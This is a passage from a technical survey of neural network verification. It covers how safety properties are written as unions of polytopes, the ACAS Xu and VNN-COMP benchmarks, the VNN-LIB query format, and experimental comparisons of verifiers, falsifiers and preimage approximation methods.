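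Suppose we replace the factor 2 in the toy network with 1.9, giving the output y′ = 1.9·max(0, x₁ − x₂), and require |y − y′| < 0.05. The violation set has two pieces, y − y′ ≥ 0.05 and y′ − y ≥ 0.05. We write the first as the row y′ − y ≤ −0.05 and encode it with the neuron ReLU(y′ − y + 0.05). At the input (2, 1), the networks output 2 and 1.9, so the neuron outputs ReLU(−0.05) = 0 and the property is false. At (1.5, 1.3), the networks output 0.4 and 0.38, and the neuron outputs 0.03.

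With m outputs, the same requirement gives 2m pieces of one row each. The combined network has more than one path from input to output, which causes single-path verifiers the same trouble as copying x to the suffix.

Shriver and colleagues found one published benchmark that their algorithm did not support, a property of an adaptive cruise control system over time. They suggested unrolling it into a fixed number of steps, with networks chained from one step to the next. The rules for how the vehicle moves between steps would then have to be part of the combined network. *Increasing the Applicability of Verification Tools for Neural Networks* (Shriver, 2022) extends the approach in this direction, with rules for rewriting networks and models of their environment as well as properties. Each rule produces problems that an existing tool supports, and the tool's answers translate back into answers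 about the original problem.

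## What published benchmarks and the shared query format contain

The proofs in the second section establish which properties unions of polytopes can express, but not which properties people write. Most properties in published catalogues combine a box of inputs with a few linear inequalities on the outputs, so unions of polytopes cover nearly all of them. This coverage is weaker evidence of generality than it seems, because many of the people who write the properties also build the tools that read them.

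### Two catalogues from 2021

To test whether their assumptions were general enough, Shriver and colleagues collected benchmarks from the five verifiers in their study, the VNN-COMP competition and four other recent papers. A benchmark is a set of related properties and the networks they apply to. Their reduction covers every property in 16 of the 17 benchmarks. The exception is the cruise controller from the previous section, whose properties concern behaviour over time. Their tool, which accepts only unions of boxes as input constraints, covers 13 benchmarks completely and two more in part.

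Shriver and colleagues also sorted the properties into eight types, and the reduction handles all of them except the temporal one. One of the seven types it handles, a comparison of two networks over all inputs, occurs only in a benchmark they created. The reduction therefore handles six of the seven types found in existing benchmarks.

The properties are spread unevenly across the 17 benchmarks. They total 6,631, counting the ten from ACAS Xu twice because the competition reused them.

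| Kind of property | Input set | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness near one input | Box | 6,092 |
| Comparison of two networks near one input | Box | 314 |
| Limits on output values | Box | 66 |
| Robustness or limits on output values | Another polytope | 157 |
| Behaviour over time | – | 2 |

About 92% are robustness properties on a box. Shriver and colleagues themselves conclude that the properties in use have "limited diversity".

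The 157 input sets that are not boxes come from three benchmarks:

- Neurify-DAVE has 50 limits on L1 distance, 50 on changes in brightness and 50 on changes in contrast.
- A benchmark on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has six properties about the images on a line between an original picture and an altered one that fools the network.
- A benchmark for the verifier Planet has one property that limits the noise on each pixel and also the difference in noise between neighbouring pixels.

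Most of these sets are simpler than general polytopes. The six ImageNet sets are line segments. A change of contrast also gives a segment, xᵢ = αcᵢ, if it multiplies every pixel of an image c by the same factor α. A uniform change in brightness gives a segment too. If the contrast changes are defined this way, only 51 of the 6,631 properties need an input set that is neither a box nor a segment.

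In their paper on DNNV, Shriver and colleagues list 19 benchmarks from the evaluations of 13 verifiers, many of them the same as in the first catalogue. Only two, Planet's and Neurify-DAVE, have any input constraints that are not boxes. Within those two, 151 properties are affected, out of roughly 29,600 in the whole list, or about one in 200. (Two benchmarks of 10,000 robustness properties each account for most of that total.)

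### The ACAS Xu properties

ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The *lowest* output determines the advisory. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which makes 186 problems.

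The inputs are the distance ρ to the other aircraft, the direction θ in which it lies, its heading ψ relative to one's own, and the two speeds. In property 3, as Katz and colleagues defined it for Reluplex, the other aircraft is nearly straight ahead and flying towards one's own:

- 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians
- ψ ≥ 3.10 radians, where the largest possible value is π
- own speed at least 980 feet per second, and the other aircraft's at least 960, where the largest possible value of each is 1,200

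The input region is a box with ten rows. The property requires that "clear of conflict", the advisory not to turn, does not have the lowest score. If y₀ is its score, the acceptable outputs satisfy y₀ > y₁ or y₀ > y₂ or y₀ > y₃ or y₀ > y₄, a union of four halfspaces. A violation must satisfy all ten input rows and the four reversed inequalities, y₀ ≤ y₁, y₀ ≤ y₂, y₀ ≤ y₃ and y₀ ≤ y₄, so the violation set is a single polytope with 14 rows.

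Other properties place the "or" elsewhere. The table counts the pieces and rows that the outputs contribute to each violation set.

| Property | Requirement on the outputs | Pieces | Rows in each piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One score stays below a limit | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | "Clear of conflict" is not the highest | 1 | 4 |
| 3, 4 | "Clear of conflict" is not the lowest | 1 | 4 |
| 5, 6, 9, 10 | A named advisory is the lowest | 4 | 1 |
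| 7 | Neither strong turn is the lowest | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" is the lowest | 3 | 4 |

Property 6 has an "or" in its input constraints as well. The other aircraft is far away and may be on either side, but not within 0.7 radians of straight ahead, so θ lies between 0.7 and π or between −π and −0.7. These two input boxes, combined with four output pieces, make eight convex pieces in DNF.

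### Sets that early verifiers accepted

The survey by Liu and colleagues is a record of what verifiers could read around 2020. It sorts 18 methods by the input and output sets they accept. Fourteen take only boxes as input sets, and three of those require all sides of the box to have the same length. The other four, ExactReach, AI2, MaxSens and Neurify, take a polytope in halfspace form. (The table partly reflects the survey's own implementations. The original AI2 took a zonotope.)

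The output sets vary more. Five methods accept one halfspace, four accept a polytope, and four accept a box or a single interval. The remaining five, including Reluplex and MIPVerify, accept the complement of a polytope, which is the form of ACAS Xu property 3. The outputs that violate the property then form a convex polytope, which an optimiser can add directly to its constraints.

None of the 18 entries is a general union, so a user checking property 7 would have had to run such a method once for each piece. Liu and colleagues defend their use of single polytopes by noting that finitely many polytopes can approximate any closed and bounded set to any accuracy. However, the approximation can have an enormous number of facets, as it does for a ball in many dimensions.

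### The benchmarks of VNN-COMP 2025

By 2025 the competition's rules included unions. According to Kaulen and colleagues, each specification defines the counterexamples as an "or" of "ands" on both the inputs and the outputs, which is the violation set in DNF. The competition scored 25 benchmarks, and the organisers' report describes 22 of them.

The input sets are still mostly boxes. They include small changes to every pixel of a photograph, ranges for the state of a control system, and the square from −2 to 2 in both directions. In safeNLP, a benchmark about sentences, the network receives each sentence as a list of 30 numbers. Each box is the smallest one containing the points for many rewordings of a sentence that preserve its meaning. Most points in such a box don't correspond to any of the rewordings, so a violation there may not be a failure on any real text.

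The output formulas range from one row to long unions. For networks in lattice form, the output must stay on one side of a random number. For a classifier with 200 image categories, the violations of robustness form a union of 199 pieces with one row each. The SAT ReLU benchmark uses a single piece with two rows, y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. Its networks encode random 3-SAT formulas, much as in the hardness proof in the fifth section, except that the clauses are in the network instead of the precondition. The first row requires the formula to be true, and the second requires the inputs to be whole numbers.

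YOLO, an object detector, needs a more complicated formula. It outputs five bounding boxes for each of 169 cells of an image, and the property holds if at least one box identifies the object with enough confidence. A violation therefore requires every relevant box to fail, each through low confidence or a wrong label. The formula for a violation has the same pattern of clauses as in the second section, so the number of convex pieces can double with each clause.

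Benchmarks with curved constraints usually put the curved part in the network. For example, ml4acopf tests whether a network's predictions for a power grid satisfy the laws of electrical flow, which contain squares, sines and cosines. VNN-LIB has no sines or cosines, so the benchmark adds layers to the network that compute how much the predictions violate each law, and the specification only limits the size of the violations. In a benchmark on distribution shift, a second network turns a few parameters into distorted images of a digit. The set of distorted images is curved, but the verifier receives only simple constraints on the parameters.

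LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark about the stability of a flying robot, restricts the inputs to a ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂, where V is a learned function that measures the distance from a stable state. If the network also outputs V(x), the ring becomes two linear inequalities on that output. The benchmark's networks use only ReLUs, so the ring is also a finite union of polyhedra over the inputs, probably with very many pieces.

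The benchmark cersyve covers safety over unbounded time by using an invariant. It joins a controller, the system's dynamics and a safety certificate into one network. A verifier then checks, for every state in a box, that certified states are safe and that one step from a certified state always ends in a certified state. Both conditions are inequalities on the network's outputs.

### A VNN-LIB query and its rows

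VNN-LIB divides a verification problem into two files. One contains the network in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models. The other contains the constraints, in a syntax borrowed from SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, describe an early version. They illustrate it with a cruise controller whose inputs are the car's speed, the relative speed of the car in front and the distance between them. For speeds from 0 to 50, relative speeds from −50 to 50 and distances up to 150, the acceleration must stay between −3 and 1. (These limits come from their formula. Their prose gives −1 and 3.)

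In the syntax of version 2.0, after an opening line with the version number, the violation set is:

```
(declare-network cruise
  (declare-input X real [3])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 50.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -50.0) (<= X[1] 50.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[2] 0.0) (<= X[2] 150.0)))
(assert (or (< Y[0] -3.0) (> Y[0] 1.0)))
```

Each operator comes before its arguments, and numbering starts at zero. All the assertions must hold at the same time, so the query is a single "and" with an "or" inside it.

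The file contains no matrix. A solver that works with Ax ≤ b has to parse the formula, expand it into two pieces and collect the coefficients itself. For the piece with Y[0] > 1, it gets these rows, once it has relaxed the strict inequality:

| X[0] | X[1] | X[2] | Y[0] | Entry of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
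| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 150 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The other piece has the same first six rows, and its last row is (0, 0, 0, 1) with the entry −3.

Parsing can take noticeable time, because a photograph with 150,528 input values needs 301,056 comparisons for its box alone. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) reports that the format's ready-made parsers run 2 to 1,000 times faster than those of some existing solvers.

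### The faults of version 1.0

Users of the format have sometimes disagreed about whether a file describes acceptable outputs or violations. Demarchi and colleagues use the output constraints to describe the safe region, but under the competition's rules and version 2.0, the whole file describes a counterexample. If a user asserted the safe range −3 ≤ Y ≤ 1 for the cruise controller, a solver following the second convention would return SAT as soon as it found one safe acceleration.

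Roy and colleagues list four shortcomings of version 1.0. The first is that it has no formal syntax, and solvers have implemented incompatible variants. The numbering of inputs shows how such incompatibilities can arise. Demarchi and colleagues let users number the entries of a table in a single sequence in row-major order, meaning row by row, but their printed formula counts column by column. In a table with two rows and three columns, counting from 0, the second entry of the first row should be number 1, but the formula gives 2. A solver that followed the formula would apply some of the bounds to the wrong pixels.

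The second shortcoming is that a query can refer to only one network, with one input and one output. To compare two networks, users have had to merge them into a single file. A solver then cannot easily reuse results about one network when analyzing the other, and the merged file isn't the one that will run in the finished product.

Version 1.0 also lacks types, so a user cannot specify whether numbers are real numbers or floating-point numbers of a certain length. Finally, it has no formal semantics, meaning no exact definition of the mathematical problem a file represents. Without one, nobody can prove that a solver or a program that rewrites queries is correct. ONNX has no formal semantics either. A working group has been developing formal semantics for part of ONNX since 2024, but it had announced no release date when Roy and colleagues wrote in 2026.

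### What version 2.0 adds

In version 2.0, a query first declares its networks, each with a name and the type and shape of every input and output. It may declare several networks, and can state that two are identical or that they have the same structure with different weights. A solver can use this to transfer bounds between the two networks.

A query can declare the same network twice, which makes properties that compare two runs easy to write. Suppose a network's output must never fall when its single input rises. The query gives the two copies inputs x and x′ and outputs y and y′, and asserts x ≤ x′ and y > y′. Apart from the strict inequality, the violation set is one polytope, given by a two-row matrix over (x, x′, y, y′). Queries can also constrain hidden neurons, which adds columns to the matrix but leaves the constraints linear.

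The types help with strict inequalities. For the constraint Y[0] < −3, a solver can safely lower the constant, as DNNF does, if the output has the type float32, but not if it has the type real. Roy and colleagues define real-valued queries separately to explicitly allow solvers to ignore rounding errors in the network, which many existing solvers already did.

The query language is defined relative to an abstract list of what any network format must supply, such as its number types and the function each network computes, so the definition does not depend on a particular release of ONNX. The whole definition is written in Agda, a proof assistant, which checks its consistency.

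### Products and "not equal"

The version 2.0 grammar can express more than unions of closed polytopes because it allows products of variables and the comparison "not equal". It has "and" and "or" but no "not", which doesn't limit what users can express because they can reverse each comparison instead. Roy and colleagues say that version 1.0 already had the same operators, so the mismatch between the format and unions of closed polytopes predates version 2.0.

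A product such as 2·X[0] is linear, but the constraint X[0]·Y[0] ≤ 1 has a curved boundary, and the second section showed that no finite union of polyhedra can equal such a set. A solver therefore has to check that each product is linear before it can build a matrix.

Relaxing strict inequalities to non-strict ones removes a "not equal" constraint entirely. The constraint Y[0] ≠ 0 means Y[0] < 0 or Y[0] > 0, a union of two open halfspaces. Relaxing both inequalities gives Y[0] ≤ 0 or Y[0] ≥ 0, which every number satisfies. For most strict inequalities, the relaxation adds only a thin boundary to the violation set, but here the boundary is all that the constraint excluded.

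A solver can follow the standard without supporting products, hidden neurons or multiple networks. Version 2.0 defines named subsets of the language, similar to those of SMT-LIB, and a standard command that other programs can use to check what a solver supports. The specifications of VNN-COMP 2025 stayed within an "or" of "ands", the form that its tools convert to rows.

That competition took place in July 2025, before version 2.0 came out in December. Roy and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the teams behind several leading solvers had committed to supporting the new version, and that VNN-COMP 2026 would include benchmarks written in it.

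### Properties written to fit the tools

Benchmark authors tend to choose properties that existing tools can read, and adapt the others until the tools can read them too. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the benchmark authors' accounts of four such changes.

| Benchmark | What the authors wanted to state | What they submitted |
|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | The output stays close to a linear function of the input | A network that also copies its input to the output, with limits on the difference |
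| ml4acopf | Predictions satisfy the laws of electrical flow | A network that computes how badly each law fails, with a limit on the result |
| MetaRoom | The label is correct for every camera position in a small range | The lowest and highest value of each pixel over that range |
| NN4Sys | A tree of networks, in which one selects the next, makes only small errors | One larger network trained to do the same task |

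Of the changed benchmarks, only ml4acopf and MetaRoom began with sets that are not unions of polytopes. The constraint in LinearizeNN is linear in the inputs and outputs together, so it is a polytope, and the stated reason for changing it was the query format. In NN4Sys, the obstacle was the structure of the network.

In MetaRoom, such a change can cause false alarms. As the camera moves along one axis, the images trace a curve through a space of 5,376 dimensions. The submitted box contains that curve, but also a vast number of images that no camera position produces, and a verifier may report a violation at one of them. The change in ml4acopf, by contrast, keeps the original meaning, and the verifier still has to handle the difficulty.

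Tool builders also influence which benchmarks exist and how much they count. Members of competing teams proposed or helped propose 12 of the 22 benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe, and seven of those 12 came from the team behind α,β-CROWN. A benchmark needed votes from at least half of the participants to enter the main track, but only one vote to enter the secondary track. In 2025, every benchmark received at least one vote.

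A benchmark author who wants results from many tools has good reason to use boxes as input sets, because some tools, such as DNNF, accept only boxes. The incentive was even stronger before there was a shared format, when Reluplex and Neurify had their properties written into the program code. In the DNNV paper, Shriver and colleagues report that no other verifier had used Neurify-DAVE, and they attribute this to its format. That benchmark contains nearly all the non-box input sets in both catalogues.

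The figure of 16 benchmarks out of 17 therefore measures how well unions of polytopes cover what researchers have published. It is much weaker evidence of how well they cover what engineers would want to state with no tool in mind. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, comes closer to showing that. Its networks predict how long a mechanical part will last. The properties require that small sensor errors change the prediction little, that the prediction moves in the right direction when the readings shift, and that certain ranges of readings give a prediction in an expected range. All of these can be written with linear inequalities, but Collins, like the other contributors, wrote its properties for the competition.

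## What experiments have measured

Most published properties can be written in halfspace form, but that doesn't show how well tools handle them in that form. Two studies by Shriver and colleagues measured how many more problems existing tools could attempt after translation and reduction. Neither compared halfspace form with another way of writing the same set. A few other experiments directly compared kinds of set, mostly on small networks.

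### Verifiers that can run a benchmark

In the DNNV study, Shriver and colleagues examined which of 13 verifiers could run on which of 19 benchmarks. Eight of the verifiers cannot handle three of the benchmarks at all, because some of the networks use activation functions other than ReLU. This leaves 223 of the 247 pairs. DNNV raised the number of these pairs that worked from 68 (30%) to 166 (74%). With DNNV, the verifier Planet could run on 16 benchmarks instead of 5, and nnenum, which computes with star sets, could run on 13 instead of 1.

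The study counted a verifier-benchmark pair as working if the verifier could run on the benchmark. It did not measure how many problems each verifier solved, or how quickly.

DNNV translates file formats, reduces properties and simplifies networks, for example by merging a layer that only rescales values into the layer before it. Shriver and colleagues give no separate figures for these steps, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from rewriting properties as inequalities. File formats probably explain a good part of it, because most of the benchmarks contain ordinary robustness properties on boxes, but nearly every verifier read them in its own way.

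### Violations found by attacks

In the DNNF study, Shriver and colleagues ran five adversarial attacks and the random tester TensorFuzz on reduced problems, and compared them with the verifiers Reluplex, Planet, Neurify and ERAN (using zonotopes). Each run had one hour, eight processor cores and 64 GB of memory. The table counts a violation if at least one tool in the group found it.

| Benchmark | Problems | Violations found by verifiers | Violations found by falsifiers |
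|---|---|---|---|
| Neurify-DAVE, box properties | 100 | 33 | 82 |
| MNIST, all images allowed | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| DroNet, all images allowed | 10 | Could not run | 10 |

The MNIST properties show what the reduction adds. Each requires the scores for two classes, a and b, to be closer to each other than either is to the score for a third class, c. This isn't a robustness property, but if we work out the absolute values, its violation set has only two convex pieces. One is

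2y_b − y_a ≤ y_c ≤ 2y_a − y_b,

and the other is the same with a and b exchanged. Three falsifiers each found violations of all 20 properties: TensorFuzz and the attacks BIM and PGD, which both take repeated small steps along the gradient. BIM and PGD also found all ten violations on DroNet. The verifiers could not run there because DroNet has shortcuts that carry values past some of its layers.

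Shriver and colleagues applied Neurify-DAVE's 50 box properties to two versions of the self-driving network. On the smaller one, with 10,277 neurons, Neurify found 33 violations and ran out of time on the other 17 properties. On the larger one, with 82,669 neurons, it ran out of memory before finding any. The median time for a falsifier to find a violation rose only from 20.2 seconds on the smaller network to 20.7 on the larger.

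DeepFool, another attack, found 44 violations on the smaller network and none on the larger, perhaps because Shriver and colleagues kept its default settings. TensorFuzz did best of the falsifiers on ACAS Xu but found no violations on DAVE. Random testing covers the five-dimensional input space of ACAS Xu far better than the 30,000-dimensional input space of DAVE.

The verifiers did best on ACAS Xu, where Neurify was often faster than the falsifiers. The falsifiers still found three violations there that the verifiers had missed.

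These counts favour falsifiers in several ways. ERAN only tries to prove properties, so it could not add violations to the verifiers' total. Planet found no violations in any benchmark and crashed on almost a fifth of the problems, and Reluplex found violations only on ACAS Xu. The 33 and 17 violations in the table must therefore all come from Neurify, a 2018 tool. Every MNIST and DroNet property was false, so those benchmarks could not show whether a tool can prove properties. Those properties also allow any image, including random noise, and a violation on noise may not matter for a drone that only receives camera images.

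The results support the reduction as a practical tool. Unmodified attacks found violations of properties they were not designed for, on networks that the verifiers could not process. The median time across all benchmarks was 16 seconds.

### Cheaper sets as filters for star sets

Bak and colleagues tested their hexatopes and octatopes by comparing several kinds of set on the same problems. They computed the exact set of outputs for seven combinations of an ACAS Xu network with property 3 or 4.

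The exact method uses star sets. At each ReLU, it solves linear programs to find out whether the neuron's input can take both signs, and if so it splits the set in two. Solving these programs takes most of the time. The method can skip many of them by first checking a simpler set that encloses the star set. If the neuron's input is positive throughout the larger set, it is also positive throughout the star set, so the method solves a linear program only when this check leaves the sign undecided.

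Each split adds an inequality, which a zonotope generally cannot represent. The verifier can ignore the inequality, which leaves the filter too large, or shrink the filter to fit the set that remains after the split, which Bak and colleagues call contraction. Contraction requires solving additional linear programs. The table gives the linear program counts summed over the seven problems.

| Filter | Linear programs to bound neurons | Linear programs for contraction | Total |
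|---|---|---|---|
| None | 465,938 | 0 | 465,938 |
| Zonotope, splits ignored | 65,431 | 0 | 65,431 |
| Zonotope with contraction | 23,574 | 83,968 | 107,542 |
| Hexatope with contraction | 19,389 | 252,063 | 271,452 |
| Octatope with contraction | 18,907 | 756,186 | 775,093 |

The second column follows the order of expressive power. Octatopes fit most closely and leave the fewest programs to solve, not far above the 13,271 that no filter could avoid because the neuron really does take both signs. But the cost of keeping the filter tight grows much faster than the saving. The crudest filter, a zonotope that ignores the splits, has the lowest total on each of the seven problems, and octatopes have a higher total than no filter at all. (These programs differ in size, so the totals are only a rough guide to running time.)

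A better implementation might narrow the gap. With five coefficients, a box has 10 rows, a hexatope's difference constraints have at most 30, and an octagon has at most 50. Contraction should therefore take about three times as much computation for hexatopes as for zonotopes, and five times as much for octatopes. The measured ratios are three for hexatopes and nine for octatopes. Even at a ratio of five, the octatope total would be about 439,000, barely better than using no filter.

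In theory, octatopes have an advantage because minimum-cost flow can replace general linear programming. Bak and colleagues also timed both methods on 38,748 optimisation problems. The commercial solver Gurobi, treating the problems as ordinary linear programs, took 0.17 milliseconds each on average. A flow algorithm from a Python library took 1.9 milliseconds, about 11 times as long, and failed on 0.65% of the problems because of numerical errors. Gurobi is highly tuned and the flow program is basic, so this result doesn't refute the theory, but the theoretical advantage has not yet produced an overall speedup.

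By the same counts, these problems are far from the worst case. Each split turns one set into two, and the hardest of the seven problems needed at most 3,779 splits, so its exact set of outputs has at most 3,780 pieces. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns. Liang and colleagues call the number of pieces in an exact output region "prohibitive", which is true in general but not for these problems. Property 3 also needs no computationally heavy conversion, because it has only 14 rows. However, Bak and colleagues chose properties 3 and 4 because earlier work had shown that exact computation was feasible for them.

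A different operation, checking containment, can take too much computation with zonotopes. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* describes a method that reuses proofs by skipping the remaining layers when the set computed at some layer for a new problem lies inside a set already proved safe. This requires fast containment checks, which the paper considers generally infeasible between zonotopes in high dimensions, in line with the co-NP-completeness result in the fifth section. The method therefore uses boxes to enclose the sets it reuses, while still propagating zonotopes through the network. Testing whether a zonotope lies inside a box takes only one sum per coordinate.

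### Competition rankings

VNN-COMP 2025 gives a broader but less controlled comparison. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds, came first. NeuralSAT, which combines a logic solver with an approximation of the network, came second. PyRAT and CORA, both based on zonotopes, came third and fourth, and NNV and nnenum, both based on star sets, came fifth and sixth.

The tools differ in too many other ways for these results to rank the set types. Only some teams chose machines with graphics processors. Every benchmark carried equal weight, and a tool scored nothing on a benchmark it did not enter. CORA entered only 9 of the 25 benchmarks and nnenum 12, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered all of them. Most tools also mix methods. For example, nnenum uses zonotopes and linear bounds alongside its star sets.

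### Approximating a preimage with polytopes

Unlike the experiments above, which start from a set of inputs, another line of work starts from a set of outputs and describes the inputs that lead to it (its preimage) with an explicit union of polytopes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, take a box of inputs and a polyhedron of outputs, both in halfspace form. They compute one union that lies inside the preimage and another that contains it, and the polytopes within each union do not overlap.

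The toy network outputs y = 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 1 and 2. The inputs that give y ≤ 1 are exactly those with x₁ − x₂ ≤ ½, which cover seven eighths of the input square.

For an inner approximation, we need an upper bound on y. The triangle around the graph of ReLU gives y ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 1, so every input with x₁ − x₂ + 1 ≤ 1 satisfies y ≤ 1. These inputs form the half of the square where x₁ ≤ x₂, which is about 57% of the preimage. For an outer approximation, we need a lower bound. Since y ≥ 2(x₁ − x₂), any input with y ≤ 1 must satisfy 2(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1, and this single inequality describes the preimage exactly.

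To improve the inner approximation, we split the square along x₁ = x₂. On one side y is 0, so that whole side belongs to the preimage. On the other side y equals 2(x₁ − x₂), so only the strip where x₁ − x₂ is between 0 and ½ belongs. Together, these two pieces cover the whole preimage. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification (2025)* describes the general procedure as alternating between linear bounds and splits.

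Zhang and colleagues compared their program with an exact method on two small tasks. The first uses a network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons to choose a parking space. The second, VCAS, uses nine networks to advise aircraft to climb or descend. The program stopped once the inner union reached 90% of the preimage's volume, or the outer union fell to 110% of it. The table gives averages.

| Task | Method | Pieces | Seconds | Volume relative to the preimage |
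|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Exact | 13 | 3,175 | 1 |
| Parking | Inner union | 4 | 1.1 | 0.945 |
| Parking | Outer union | 4 | 1.1 | 1.081 |
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 6,363 | 1 |
| VCAS | Inner union | 15 | 10.8 | 0.908 |
| VCAS | Outer union | 1 | 1.0 | 1.041 |

Giving up the last tenth of the volume saves most of the pieces and nearly all of the time. But the times exaggerate the advantage. A network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons has at most a few thousand affine regions, so the exact method's 53 minutes on the parking task probably reflect its search procedure more than the complexity of the answer. The single outer piece for VCAS also depends on the property. For another advisory, one of the nine networks needed 191 pieces and 108 seconds.

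For the parking task, an earlier method, Invprop, computed an outer approximation in 0.8 seconds, slightly faster than PREMAP. Its approximation was also slightly tighter, at 1.059 times the volume of the true preimage. On three larger controllers, PREMAP was much faster than a newer version of Invprop. For the inner approximation of Dubinsrejoin, a controller with two layers of 256 neurons, PREMAP covered 76% of the preimage with 20 pieces in 13 seconds, while Invprop covered 44% with 295 pieces in six minutes. Piece counts are not always comparable, because the unions can differ in how closely they fit the preimage. For a controller that balances a pole on a cart, PREMAP used 8 outer pieces and Invprop used 196, but Invprop's union had 1.119 times the volume of the true preimage, compared with 1.242 times for PREMAP's.

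### How the number of pieces grows

With few inputs, the number of pieces grew slowly with the size of the input region, and Zhang and colleagues describe the growth as roughly linear. For the pole-balancing controller, doubling the range of one input raised the number of inner pieces from 25 to 66 at 75% coverage. For Dubinsrejoin, tripling the range of one input raised the number from 211 to 677. But the work increased sharply as the required coverage for Dubinsrejoin approached 100%.

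Image classifiers were harder. Zhang and colleagues took a digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons and allowed every pixel to change by a fixed amount.

| Largest change per pixel | Inner pieces | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 0.07 | 40 | 0.76 | 29 |
| 0.08 | 290 | 0.75 | 218 |
| 0.09 | 563 | 0.75 | 366 |

A change of 0.06 needs hardly any splitting, but a change of 0.09 needs hundreds of pieces to cover three quarters of the preimage. These figures come from an improved version of the method that uses each split to tighten the bounds throughout the network. Without that improvement, 733 pieces covered only 17% of the preimage at 0.09.

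Difficulty depends on more than the number of inputs that can change. When only a square patch in the centre of the image could change, with each pixel taking any value from 0 to 1, a patch of 9 pixels needed one piece, but a patch of 16 pixels needed 678 pieces to cover just 43%. Larger patches in a corner were easier, with 7 pieces covering 86% for 49 pixels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that central pixels affect the output more and leave more neurons undecided, meaning able to take either sign. This agrees with the worst-case theory, in which the computation needed depends on the undecided neurons. Even a specification with 16 free inputs and 32 rows can be hard if enough neurons are undecided.

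The number of pieces also depends on the choice of split. For the controllers, cutting the range of one input in half worked better than splitting on the sign of a neuron, because one such cut can fix the signs of many neurons at once. On one small region of the pole-balancing task, input cuts produced 3 pieces and neuron splits produced 106. The image experiments used neuron splits because trying every possible cut on 784 inputs takes too much memory. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) proposes cutting the input space along arbitrary hyperplanes instead of one coordinate at a time. Each cut then adds a general linear inequality to a piece, which a polytope in halfspace form can store but a box cannot.

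### What coverage by volume means

Since the pieces do not overlap, a program can add up their volumes to check statements such as "at least 90% of these inputs get the right answer", which cannot be expressed as a violation set. Zhang and colleagues checked one such statement for VCAS in 5.6 seconds, using six pieces that covered 90.8% of the input box. A similar statement about a lunar lander controller took about seven minutes to check.

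Volume is a weaker guide in high dimensions. A box half as wide as another in each of 784 dimensions has only about 10⁻²³⁶ of its volume, so a region of violations can be wide in every dimension and still round to 0% of the volume. Zhang and colleagues also estimate coverage from random samples. In one comparison, α,β-CROWN could not determine within its 300-second limit whether a digit classifier was robust to changes of 0.04. In three seconds, PREMAP produced two pieces that covered an estimated 100% of the box. Every input in those pieces is guaranteed to get the correct label, but a proof of robustness would also have to show that the pieces leave no gap, which sampling cannot do.
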